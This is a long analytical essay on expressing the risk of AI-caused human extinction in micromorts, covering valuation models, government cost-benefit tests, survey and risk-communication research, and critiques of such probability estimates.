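Howard designed the micromort so that a person could set a price for one, then multiply it by the size of any small risk to decide whether the risk was worth taking. Someone whose price is $2.43 should turn down $200 for a job that carries 100 micromorts, but accept $300. The method works because the price per micromort hardly changes while the risk is small. At a 10% risk of death it changes a great deal, which matters when putting a money value on an extinction estimate.

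### Howard's black and white pills

In the 1980 paper that Howard and Matheson reprinted, Howard imagines offering somebody a black pill that kills instantly and painlessly with probability p, along with a payment for swallowing it. His example is a 25-year-old man who consumes $20,000 a year beyond bare survival and expects to live another 46.2 years. For this man, a life of L years with yearly consumption c has a worth of

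w = c × (L / 46.2)²,

so a 1% shorter life needs about 2% more consumption to make up for it. He also dislikes gambles. On a scale where immediate death scores 0 and unlimited wealth scores 1, a life of worth w scores

1 − e^(−w/6,000),

where the $6,000 reflects his tolerance for risk. Averaged over all the ages at which he might die, his present prospects score 0.897. Howard assumes that the man converts any payment into a yearly income for life, and looks for the payment that leaves his score unchanged.

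For small risks, the price is $2.43 per micromort, or about $10 in today's money, since US consumer prices have roughly quadrupled since 1980. At that price, removing the 270 micromorts a year that Americans then faced from motor vehicles is worth $656 to him, so Howard concluded that paying $1,000 for it would be unwise.

The white pill instead removes a risk the man already faces, such as the risk from an operation, and he has to decide how much to pay for it. The table gives both prices. Howard published the values for 0.01% and 100%, and the rest come from applying his equations to the same life table.

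| Immediate risk of death | Payment he needs to accept it | Payment he would make to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (100 micromorts) | $243 | $243 |
| 1% | about $26,000 | about $23,000 |
| 5% | about $220,000 | about $89,000 |
| 10% | over $15 million | about $140,000 |
| 100% | no sum is enough | $363,000 |

The price for accepting a micromort is still about $2.65 at a 1% risk, but reaches $4.40 at 5% and more than $150 at 10%. It rises because a large payment gives the man a richer life to lose, while each further dollar adds less to that life. Unlimited wealth scores only 1 if he survives, so taking the pill for unlimited wealth scores 1 − p, where p is the risk of death. His current life scores 0.897, so he should refuse every offer once p passes 10.3%, including any offer to play Russian roulette, where the risk is 1 in 6.

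The price for removing a risk is instead limited by the man's wealth. He could raise $363,000 by selling all his future consumption beyond bare survival. Howard used this contrast to answer people who object to putting any finite value on a life. He argued that a person can consistently refuse every sum offered for his own life and still have only a limited amount to spend on saving it.

The 10.3% ceiling depends on Howard's assumption that money can add only so much to a life. If satisfaction kept growing with wealth without limit, every risk short of certain death would have a price, even if it were absurdly high. *Your Money or Your Life* (Smith and Keeney, 2005) keeps a similar limit but lets people borrow and save instead of buying an income for life. Its example is a 30-year-old professor who expects 44.15 more years in perfect health. Unlimited wealth would improve his prospects by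 the equivalent of only about two of those years, so he should refuse any immediate risk of death above about 4.5%, whatever the payment.

### The value of a statistical life

Governments use the same kind of price when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The value of a statistical life is what people would pay to remove a small risk of death, divided by the size of that risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $118 to remove 10 micromorts, they would together pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate what people would pay by asking them or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they want for dangerous work.

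Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a statistical life in 2021 was $11.8 million, or $11.80 per micromort. The department's range ran from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Gilson wrote in January 2026 that the federal government generally uses $10 million, which makes $10 per micromort a convenient round number.

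None of these figures is the price of a whole life. *Life and Death Choices* illustrates this with a man who hands a robber $1,000 to stay alive and another who accepts $10 billion for his heirs in exchange for dying. Answers to questions about certain death vary widely, so economists ask about small changes in risk instead.

Legal writers have already disagreed about whether the price of a micromort should depend on the size of the risk. The American judge Richard Posner, considering the chance that a particle accelerator might destroy the planet, valued each life at only $50,000, or five cents per micromort, because the risk was so small. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis of the same danger, rejects this discount on the grounds that a life is worth the same however likely its loss, and restores a standard value of $5 million. Howard's model supports the objection for small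 risks, because the price per micromort barely changes between a chance of one in a billion and one in a thousand. The principle fails for large risks, because the price a person would demand for each micromort rises as the risk grows.

### A 10% risk in daily slices

At $10 per micromort, a 10% risk of extinction comes to 100,000 micromorts, or $1 million per person. Many people would refuse a 10% risk of death at any price, so this figure doesn't measure what they would accept to take it. People also couldn't pay that much to avoid the risk, because it is nearly twelve years of US output per person.

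Spread evenly over ten years, the same risk is 29 micromorts a day, and the price is $290 a day. That looks much more like an ordinary trade, and someone might well accept it for a day of unusually dangerous work. But a person who accepts it every day for a decade has taken on the whole 10% risk for about $1.06 million, even if they would have refused that sum for the whole risk at once.

Agreeing to one day doesn't commit him to the rest. After a month he has faced nearly 900 micromorts, and he can stop or ask for a higher price now that he is richer. Nobody has made people an offer like this for AI, so the daily price wrongly suggests that they can decide each day whether to accept the risk.

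Counting by the day also makes it easy to miss that 29 micromorts a day comes to about 10,500 a year, ten times the limit of about 1,000 up to which Howard treats the price per micromort as constant.

Spreading a risk over time makes it somewhat cheaper, because the person lives longer before any death. Howard priced an extra 250 micromorts every year for life at a single payment of $13,000. That is about $1.10 for each of the 11,500 or so micromorts, less than half his usual price, because many of them fall late in life. Howard's equations also imply that the young man would want a little under $1 million in 1980 dollars, paid at the start, to accept a 10% risk spread over ten years. Multiplying 100,000 micromorts by $2.43 gives $243,000, about a quarter of that.

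A 5% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 690 micromorts a year, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 50. Both of these lower estimates are within Howard's range, so someone who accepts the second can reasonably value removing the risk for a year at about $500. Howard would still have treated that risk as serious if someone else imposed it. He suggested that courts might stop anyone from imposing a risk worth more than about $10 to the person exposed, which for his young man is four micromorts.

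### Jones's estimate of what to spend

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks a white-pill question about AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from a value of $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year of output per person. Multiplying in this way treats 10,000 micromorts as though each had the small-risk price. His full model allows for the fact that people have to pay out of their income, and gives up the next dollar more reluctantly as spending rises. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

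s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

- η is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%.
- δ is the chance of extinction.
- V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With average consumption of $56,000 a year, $10 million is about 180 years.

If η is 0.01 and δ is 1%, the best share is about 1.8%.

In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that the US should then spend 15.8% of its GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Doubling the initial risk to 2% raises the best share only to 23.2%, because the extra spending reduces consumption further. In ten million simulations with other assumptions, the best share averaged 8.1%, though it was zero in a third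 of them. These results count only people alive today.

The baseline in his March 2025 draft seems to contain an error, which shows up when the spending is priced in micromorts. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs each person about $88,000, even if income is set at the $56,000 a year that Jones uses for consumption. This removes about 3,300 micromorts per person, so each costs $27, although a micromort is worth only about $10 in the model. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption but treats ten years of consumption as one unit, so it counts one year of the spending instead of ten.

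When the cost is counted in full, the best amount to spend in the baseline case falls to zero, and 15.8% becomes the best amount for a 10% risk within ten years. On these assumptions, very large spending would still make sense to someone who accepts Hinton's figure, but not to someone who puts the risk at 1%. For the superforecasters' estimate, which is only about 0.05% per decade at a constant rate, the best amount in the model is zero with or without the correction.

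The results also depend on how effectively spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Jones used plausible guesses and varied them widely. He offers the COVID-19 pandemic as a benchmark, since Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, but concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. He told Gilson that he could not give an exact figure for AI, only that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His suggested minimum of 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

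Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask the black-pill question for society as a whole in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They suppose that AI raises economic growth to 30% a year but might kill everyone as soon as it takes over. A planner who weighs everyone's welfare would accept this gamble only if the chance of extinction were below 0.28%, or 2,800 micromorts. Bostrom's limit is much higher, at 97%, because success in his simplest model adds centuries of life. In Growiec and Prettner's model, people mostly gain consumption, which benefits them little once they are rich. Jones likewise found in earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality.

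Growiec and Prettner also estimate what their planner would pay if nobody could halt AI development. Even if the probability of a bad outcome is about 1%, a figure they associate with LeCun, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to guarantee a good one. This assumes money can buy complete safety, a much more generous assumption than any in Jones's baseline.

### Shulman and Thornley's test for governments

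Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley avoid most of the difficulty with large risks by pricing only the part of the risk that a policy would remove. They consider nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates, they put the average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade at about 1%, or 10,000 micromorts, roughly ten times the risk from cars.

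Shulman and Thornley then describe precautions that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that these would lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe might kill five people in nine, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points, or 550 micromorts. Across 330 million people, that is 181,500 expected deaths. At the Department of Transportation's lowest value of $7 million per life, preventing those deaths is worth $1.27 trillion. They discount this by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost.

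The government would spend about $1,200 per person to remove 550 micromorts, or $2.20 per micromort. After discounting, the lowest official price is $3.56. A constant price is reliable for a reduction of 550 micromorts, though not for the total risk of 10,000. The reduction is the right quantity to price here because it is what the decision changes.

The figure of 0.1 percentage points has the weakest support. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds like this one and claim that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This explains what the figure means but gives little evidence for it. They consider 0.5 points more realistic. At that figure, with the department's main value of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits would be more than twenty times the costs.

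Shulman and Thornley's conclusion also depends on how they value life. If they price years of healthy life at $100,000 each instead of using the value of a statistical life, the benefit falls to $412 billion, barely above the cost. At $50,000, a threshold American analysts often use in medicine, the benefit would be about $206 billion, less than the package costs. They regard that threshold as arbitrary and out of date, and think many of the individual measures would still be worth their cost under it.

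The calculation shows less about AI than it seems to, because research on AI safety and governance accounts for at most $10 billion of the package and most of the money goes to preventing pandemics. Shulman and Thornley don't estimate separately how much the AI spending would achieve. They also count Ord's 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI as a chance that at least five billion people die, although his definition includes outcomes that people survive. Even so, with the same $7 million value and 7% discount rate, $10 billion of AI spending would only need to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion people by about 1 in 65,000 over the decade to pay for itself.

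## How readers respond to risk units and comparisons

In a survey run for comparison with the 2022 forecasting tournament, Karger and colleagues asked the same group of people twice how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The two median answers differed by a factor of 600,000. The survey is the closest thing to an experiment on what happens when people consider an AI risk beside everyday ones.

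### One sample, two answers

The researchers recruited 912 college graduates online. The participants first answered the tournament's questions in percentages, and their median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lie between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians.

The researchers then surveyed the same sample again, this time giving ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People now had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

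The first answer for AI equals 20,000 micromorts over the whole period, and the second equals 0.03. AI extinction is 6,000 times as likely as a given person's death by lightning under the first answer and a hundredth as likely under the second.

The study can't show what caused the fall, because several things changed at once. People answered in odds instead of percentages, and they had just read a list that included some very rare events. They were also answering for the second time, so they may have guessed that the researchers thought their first answers were too high. To separate these effects, researchers would have to randomly assign people to answer in percentages or odds, with or without the examples. Another version could list only common events, such as a die landing on five, to test whether odds alone still produce tiny answers.

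Some evidence suggests that the examples affect people's answers. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview, Karger describes a later version of the survey that left out the rarest examples. Several people then chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger was not sure whether they were very bad at judging small probabilities or only wanted to say that the risk is very low.

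Neither median looks much like a considered belief. Anyone who sincerely puts the risk at 1 in 30 million is more than 99.9999% sure that AI will not cause extinction this century, which is a lot of confidence about events decades away. But percentages distort answers too. A person who thinks in whole percentages cannot give an answer between zero and 1%, and 1% is 10,000 micromorts. Karger's example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a *New York Times* podcast that she was an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

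By September 2024 the institute had not tested the second format on experts or superforecasters. It probably affects them less, since superforecasters are used to probabilities and many of the experts already had a view. But even a much smaller effect would matter. If the format lowered the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of only 100, their daily figure would fall from 0.14 micromorts to 0.0014.

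Researchers can test which question formats produce the most accurate answers by asking people about small risks whose probabilities are known, such as the chance of being killed by a falling fridge. Karger's collaborator Pavel Atanasov was leading such an experiment. Its early results, from a few hundred people, suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers than others.

### Asking for a probability and giving one

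The 600,000-fold difference comes from asking survey respondents for a number, so it doesn't measure how readers would respond to a printed figure such as "29 micromorts a day". It does suggest taking care over which comparisons to print beside such a figure. The people who picked the lowest probability on the list were using the examples as a scale, and readers may do the same. They may disbelieve a figure of 10% in a table with lightning and parachute jumps, where AI may look like one more remote danger, but find it quite plausible in a table with heart disease and cigarettes. Asking readers for their own estimates before showing them either table would avoid this influence.

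Experts also find some formats difficult. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to get probabilities from specialists in oesophageal cancer. The researchers first gave them a line marked only 0, 0.5 and 1, but the specialists felt they had little to go by and seemed to space their marks to look neat. The researchers then asked them to picture a hundred patients with certain characteristics, which was demanding if not impossible because the cancer is rare in the Netherlands. Lotteries didn't work well either, because the situations they described were often rare or unethical and so hard to imagine. All three problems would be worse for extinction, which nobody has seen. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds like this one, which is similar to picturing a hundred patients, except that readers have no past cases to draw on.

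Surveys of the public have also produced different results from similar questions. In an earlier poll of Americans by the research group Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction before 2100 was around 15%, more than seven times the college graduates' first answer. The most common response in that poll was about 1%, so a large group thought the danger was slight, which the median doesn't show.

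How many people name AI as a likely cause of human extinction depends on how the question is asked. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. After weighting the sample to match the population, it estimated that 9% of the public would name AI. Rethink Priorities (2024) compares this with open-ended surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, in which about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI. When the pollster YouGov gave British people a list that included AI, about 17% picked it. YouGov's respondents seem to have picked only about two items each instead of three, which should have lowered the figure, so the list may have had a larger effect than the percentages suggest. Without a list, some people may never have thought of AI as a cause of extinction, and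 others may have worried that naming it would sound silly.

In the same survey, 25% named asteroids, solar flares and other cosmic events, nearly three times as many as named AI. A person's risk of dying in an asteroid impact is about 0.01 micromorts a year, while even the superforecasters' low estimate for AI works out to about 50. Respondents weren't asked how likely each cause was, so they may have been listing the disasters they had heard most about.

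### Percentages, frequencies and changing denominators

The format of a number also affects how large a risk seems. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023) review research on this, much of it about medicine and COVID-19, in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*. People generally see a 5% chance as less risky than "1 in 20 people", and 1 in 20 as less risky than 10 in 200, although all three are equal.

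This finding may have the same cause as the apparently conflicting result in Karger's survey, where percentages produced much higher answers than odds. To many people, 0.1% probably sounds low and 1 in 1,000 fairly high, so somebody who wants to express "possible, but very unlikely" may pick a larger probability when answering in percentages. That would explain the direction of the difference, though it can hardly account for a factor of 600,000.

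Comparing risks in the "1 in X" format, such as 1 in 500 and 1 in 700, takes some mental effort, and a few readers will mistake the bigger denominator for the bigger risk. Schneider and colleagues therefore advise against this format. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 260 and the domain experts' 3% is about 1 in 33, so a hurried reader could easily think the superforecasters gave the higher estimate.

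Micromorts avoid this problem because the denominator is always a million, so a larger number always means a larger risk over the same period. They also avoid decimals for most risks below 1%, where, according to the review, frequencies may be more useful than percentages. But if people respond to the size of the count, as they do with 10 in 200, the choice of period affects how large a risk seems as well as the number used to express it. A 10% chance of extinction might seem larger as 100,000 micromorts than as 29 a day. This is only a guess from related findings, because none of the experiments described here showed anyone an AI risk in micromorts or microlives.

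Patients are also more likely to choose a treatment when it is described as having a 95% survival rate than when it is described as having a 5% death rate. Schneider and colleagues recommend giving both figures, but the micromort counts only deaths. To balance "29 micromorts a day", a writer would have to add that the reader has a 99.9971% chance of not dying that way today, which is accurate but sounds absurd. The balanced version is much easier to read when it covers the whole decade, as a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of avoiding it.

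A ratio such as "98 times the risk of dying on the roads" has a different weakness because it doesn't show how large either risk is. The review recommends reporting relative figures alongside the baseline or the absolute change.

Research on weather forecasts suggests that format may matter less than whether the number fits the reader's decision. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes experiments, published in 2008, on how to present the chance of strong winds. In one, people had to decide whether to post a warning for winds above 20 knots. They made few errors when given the probability of winds above 20 knots and far more when given the probability of winds below 20 knots, although either figure can be worked out from the other. Switching between positive and negative wording, frequencies and probabilities, or high and low chances made much less difference.

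A risk stated in micromorts is more useful to a patient deciding whether to have an operation than to a voter deciding which AI policies to support, because the voter needs to know how much each policy would change the risk.

### Comparisons with unrelated risks

Chemical companies were telling people living near their plants that emissions were less dangerous than cigarettes long before anyone compared AI with driving. In a 1988 manual for plant managers, Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic ranked types of risk comparison by how acceptable they expected the public to find them. They put comparisons of the same risk at two different times, or of different estimates of the same risk, near the top, and comparisons with unrelated risks such as driving or smoking last.

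By this ranking, comparing the AI researchers' latest median of 10% with the 5% from the previous survey would be better than comparing either figure with road deaths. But the ranking was based mostly on professional judgement. In 1990 Emilie Roth and colleagues asked four groups of people to rate the acceptability of 14 example comparisons from the manual, and found no correlation between the ratings and the manual's predictions.

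This result weakens the intuitive general rule against unrelated comparisons, but it doesn't show that comparisons with driving are harmless. People judging sentences about somebody else's chemical plant may be more forgiving than people who live next to one, and readers can find a comparison acceptable and still be misled by it.

Sandman later worked with Neil Weinstein and Paul Miller on risk ladders, charts that list risks from largest at the top to smallest at the bottom. They found that a risk's position on the ladder affected how threatening people thought it was, even when the risk stayed the same. A table of micromorts works in much the same way, so the superforecasters' 0.14 micromorts a day could appear near the top if the table included enough smaller risks.

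### Sandman on denial and futility

By 2016, when he wrote about the claim that extinction was likelier than a car crash, Sandman had concluded that statistics of any kind have little effect on how seriously people take a risk. He distinguishes a risk's hazard (how much harm it is likely to do) from its outrage (how much it upsets people). He thinks people usually consider a risk serious because they are upset about it, and that the reverse is much less common. Risks that are involuntary, exotic, dreaded or controlled by someone else upset people more than familiar risks they choose themselves.

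He illustrates the difference with two hazards from an article he wrote in 1987. The first kills 50 anonymous people a year across the country. The second has a one-in-ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people within the next decade. Both average 50 deaths a year, but he expects the public to accept the first and reject the second.

His example leaves out the difference in individual risk, which micromorts show. The United States then had about 240 million people, so the first hazard comes to 0.2 micromorts per person per year. Each of the 5,000 neighbours faces over 10,000 micromorts a year, about 50,000 times as much. That is a 10% chance of death within ten years, the same as Hinton's estimate for AI. The neighbours would have good reason to be more upset even if the deaths came one at a time.

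Extinction has several of the features that upset people, so Sandman asks why so few do anything about it. He gives five reasons:

- Some people find the fear unbearable and go into denial. If a campaigner mistakes this for apathy and stresses how serious the danger is, they only retreat further.
- Many think that nothing can be done, or nothing that they themselves could do. Any driver can list ways to avoid a crash, but few people could name one that reduces the chance of an AI takeover.
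- Hardly anyone feels personally responsible for preventing extinction, as a driver does for not crashing.
- A catastrophe larger than any in history seems too unlikely to bother with. People round "extremely unlikely" down to "impossible".
- The precautions may upset people more than the danger does. In the case of AI, the benefits that people look forward to make them reluctant to consider the risk.

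A comparison with car crashes addresses only the fourth reason, and Sandman doubts that it would address even that one very well. Many readers would reply that such a huge disaster must be extremely unlikely, whatever the calculation shows. The respondents who chose the lowest probability on Karger's list may have reasoned this way.

Sandman also describes a seesaw, in which people who are torn about a risk tend to focus on either its severity or its low probability, whichever others are neglecting. If an official stresses how unlikely extinction is, they answer that it would be terrible. A daily figure in micromorts draws attention to the low probability, so it might alarm these readers even when the writer meant to reassure them. Readers with no opinion would tend to accept the writer's emphasis, and those with firm opinions would ignore it.

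His account is plausible, but it relies mainly on more than forty years of consulting and some research by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others on how people treat unlikely events. Most of his clients with rare but catastrophic risks wanted help calming people down. He doesn't test an extinction comparison, and his claim that teaching people the statistics does "shockingly little good" is a judgement from experience.

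### Reactions to a personal risk of death

In 2022, a young man in Britain calculated that AI was his most likely cause of early death. Forum readers responded to his post in several ways. One found it very uncomfortable, partly because they worried about the mental health of young people in that community, some of whom already thought a great deal about dying in a catastrophe.

The author shared the worry about mental health, which had been his main hesitation before posting, but pointed out that 3.7% over thirty years was not very high. This didn't reassure everyone. One person was frightened instead by the baseline he had included for perspective, having never realised that the ordinary risk of dying within thirty years was about 5%.

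Other readers thought a figure for personal risk might help. One imagined being a general in a war or a scientist on the Manhattan Project, and expected to work with more commitment if the danger felt real. But another commenter worried that people who dwell on their own deaths would think less imaginatively and make worse career decisions. The author thought AI risk usually sounds abstract and remote, which puts it at a disadvantage beside more visible problems.

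These were a handful of comments on a forum where most people already took the subject seriously. They show that the same number can frighten one reader and motivate another, but they don't show how common either reaction would be among the public.

### An hour of argument at Harvard

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of audience surveys from before and after the event. The event consisted of a 13-minute talk, about 35 minutes of conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, and audience questions. Around 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

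People answered the AI Impacts question about extinction or severe disempowerment, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

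| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' answers changed the most. The fall among experts amounts to two people, so it may well be chance. There was no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even when they answer anonymously. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Their median before the talk was already 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, although the researchers' question didn't assume unimpeded development.

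The answer ranges could also have affected the results. The lowest range, "under 5%", was labelled "very unlikely or impossible", and Kestin and Soares counted it as 2.5%. Someone who thought the chance was 1 in 30 million would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 4%. The next range, from 5% to 20%, was labelled "unlikely", though it includes the risk of death in Russian roulette. Like the answers to the general AI Impacts question, these answers can't be converted directly into micromorts.

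Argument changed people's estimates much less than changing the question did. An hour of argument at Harvard raised the mean by about an eighth, and Rodriguez and Harris report that the AI experts' median in the 2022 tournament fell from 6% to 3% over months of debate. The comparison is rough because different people answered different questions in each case, but a factor of two is far smaller than the factor of 600,000 from changing the question. Karger suggests that opinions about policy may be steadier, since people whose risk estimates differ tenfold can still want the same precautions.

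The Harvard audience's average confidence also rose, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale and by 0.8 points among those who had known only a little about the subject. Schneider and colleagues distinguish communication that aims to persuade, which succeeds if people change their beliefs or behaviour, from communication that aims to inform, which succeeds if they understand the evidence and can use it. The Harvard surveys measured belief and confidence, but not understanding. To test whether micromorts inform people, researchers could show them "29 micromorts a day for ten years" and ask roughly how likely they would be to die from that risk.

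## What a per-person figure leaves out

A figure such as "29 micromorts a day for ten years" doesn't show whether it comes from death records or a person's judgement, whether everyone else would die at the same time, or whether the reader can do anything about the danger. Critics have objected on all three grounds to comparing AI with everyday risks, though some of the objections are stronger than others.

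### Counted deaths and judged probabilities

In *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, AISafetyIsNotLongtermist (2022), a young man, estimated that he had a 3.7% chance of being killed by AI within 30 years and a 5.3% chance of dying from anything else. As soon as he posted the calculation, one critic objected that charting the two figures together was misleading, because the 5.3% came from counting recent deaths, while the 3.7% was an attempt to predict something that has never happened.

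He replied that the 5.3% was a forecast too. He had applied current British death rates to the next three decades, which assumes no great medical advances, no pandemic much worse than the last one and no major war. He agreed that the AI figure was less reliable, but thought the difference was one of degree. Both numbers were probabilities of his own death, so he could compare them, just as he would want a government to compare the risk of nuclear war with everyday dangers.

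Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, also treat the difference as one of degree, but a very large one. They suggest that estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past accidents an insurer uses. AI has no similar past events, and no theory like the physics that lets astronomers extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement, which varies enormously from person to person. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more. Those two probabilities are equivalent to 0.09 and 4.7 micromorts a day. For an American, AI would be a third as dangerous as the roads at the lower figure and 16 times as dangerous at the higher one.

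Forecasters' track records are little help in judging their forecasts of small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second would put a parachute jump at 10,000 micromorts instead of 8.5. Yet under a standard scoring rule, on the order of a hundred million forecasts would be needed to show reliably that the first was better.

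In *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), the statistician Steven Stern (not the economist behind the Stern Review) raises a more basic difficulty. The traditional view defines a probability as a frequency in repeated trials, and extinction can't be repeated. Anyone can check a forecaster's 1 in 6 chance of rain by looking up how often it rained after such forecasts, but nobody can do this for Ord's 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe. Stern thinks estimates like Ord's can still work as a ranking. Ord puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10 and the risk from asteroids at 1 in a million, and readers can learn something from that order even if neither value is right.

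If only the ranking is reliable, converting an estimate into micromorts is a mistake, because the conversion uses the estimate's numerical value. But Howard's view of probability doesn't require repeated trials, and the familiar risks used for comparison also depend on some judgement. Nobody can repeat one person's drive to work tomorrow, so anyone who quotes a road death rate for it is judging that this driver resembles the millions in the count. That is a modest assumption for driving, whereas the whole number for AI depends on judgement.

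Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published estimates of existential hazards and concluded that people cannot set priorities between dangers without quantifying them. They also acknowledge that quantification can go badly wrong. Two analyses used the same simple model to estimate the chance that experiments on influenza viruses would start a pandemic, and their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, which is more than the six between one micromort and certain death.

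### Error ranges

The forum critic also wanted the chart to show error ranges. If the AI estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the young man's risk from AI is between 0.37% and 37%, and AI accounts for between 6% and 87% of his total risk of dying young. Given those ranges, the critic didn't think AI could be called the man's most likely reason to die young.

The author asked what such a range means. An error range around a length shows where the true length probably lies. But his 3.7% already expressed uncertainty, and he couldn't say what true value it might differ from. His best suggestion was that the range might cover the answers he would reach after much more thought. Another commenter warned that readers tend to find error ranges on made-up probabilities more rigorous than the probabilities themselves. The critic thought a wide range simply showed that nobody knows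 much.

Only the average estimate matters for a person's own chance of dying. If the young man considers 0.37%, 3.7% and 37% equally plausible, his chance of dying from AI is their average, 13.7%, and AI's share of early deaths rises from 41% to 72%. So the critic's range, taken at face value, could be a reason to worry more. The author assumed that a low-confidence estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. That justifies using 3.7% only if the possible errors above and below it balance on average. Equally likely tenfold errors don't balance, because the underestimate is off by more percentage points than the overestimate.

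A figure in micromorts leaves out the spread of possible risks, which matters for deciding what to do next. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that the distribution of risk around a central estimate is at least as important as the estimate. For example, a firm 10% risk and an even chance of the risk being zero or 20% both come to 100,000 micromorts. In the second case, though, research could show which is true, and it might be worth spending a lot to find out before building anything dangerous.

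### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Both sides of the forum argument made mistakes. The critic first gave the lower end of the range as 0.6% instead of 6%. On a second forum, the commenter nostalgebraist noticed that the spreadsheet counted some deaths from AI in years when the author would already have died of something else. Correcting this lowered the 41% only slightly.

Slips matter far more when the calculated risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

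P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so a reader allows only a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. Together these give a one in a million chance of catastrophe, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk rises from a thousandth of a micromort to about one micromort, almost all of it from the chance that the report is wrong.

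A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. One study that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory put the chance of a disaster below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument took about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would add up to about 0.3%. The analysis did contain a flaw, and the collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published a correction. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed anything else. Their corrected estimate was even lower than the original.

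Ord and colleagues write that correcting for the chance that the reasoning behind an estimate is wrong matters little when the probability is moderately high. It might turn 10% into 10.001%, and it can raise or lower the estimate. The superforecasters' 0.38% lies between such probabilities and the very small ones for which the correction matters most. Someone who sees a 1 in 10 chance that their reasoning is badly wrong, and would put the risk at 3% in that case, should raise the estimate from 0.38% to 0.64%. The daily figure would then rise from 0.14 to 0.24 micromorts, which is noticeable but small compared with the disagreement among the experts.

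A careful forecaster will already have allowed for the chance that their model is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that this makes the forecast a guess, because the model can't be used to estimate that chance. They are right, but a forecaster who dismisses the risk of extinction is also guessing.

### A thousand separate risks and one shared risk

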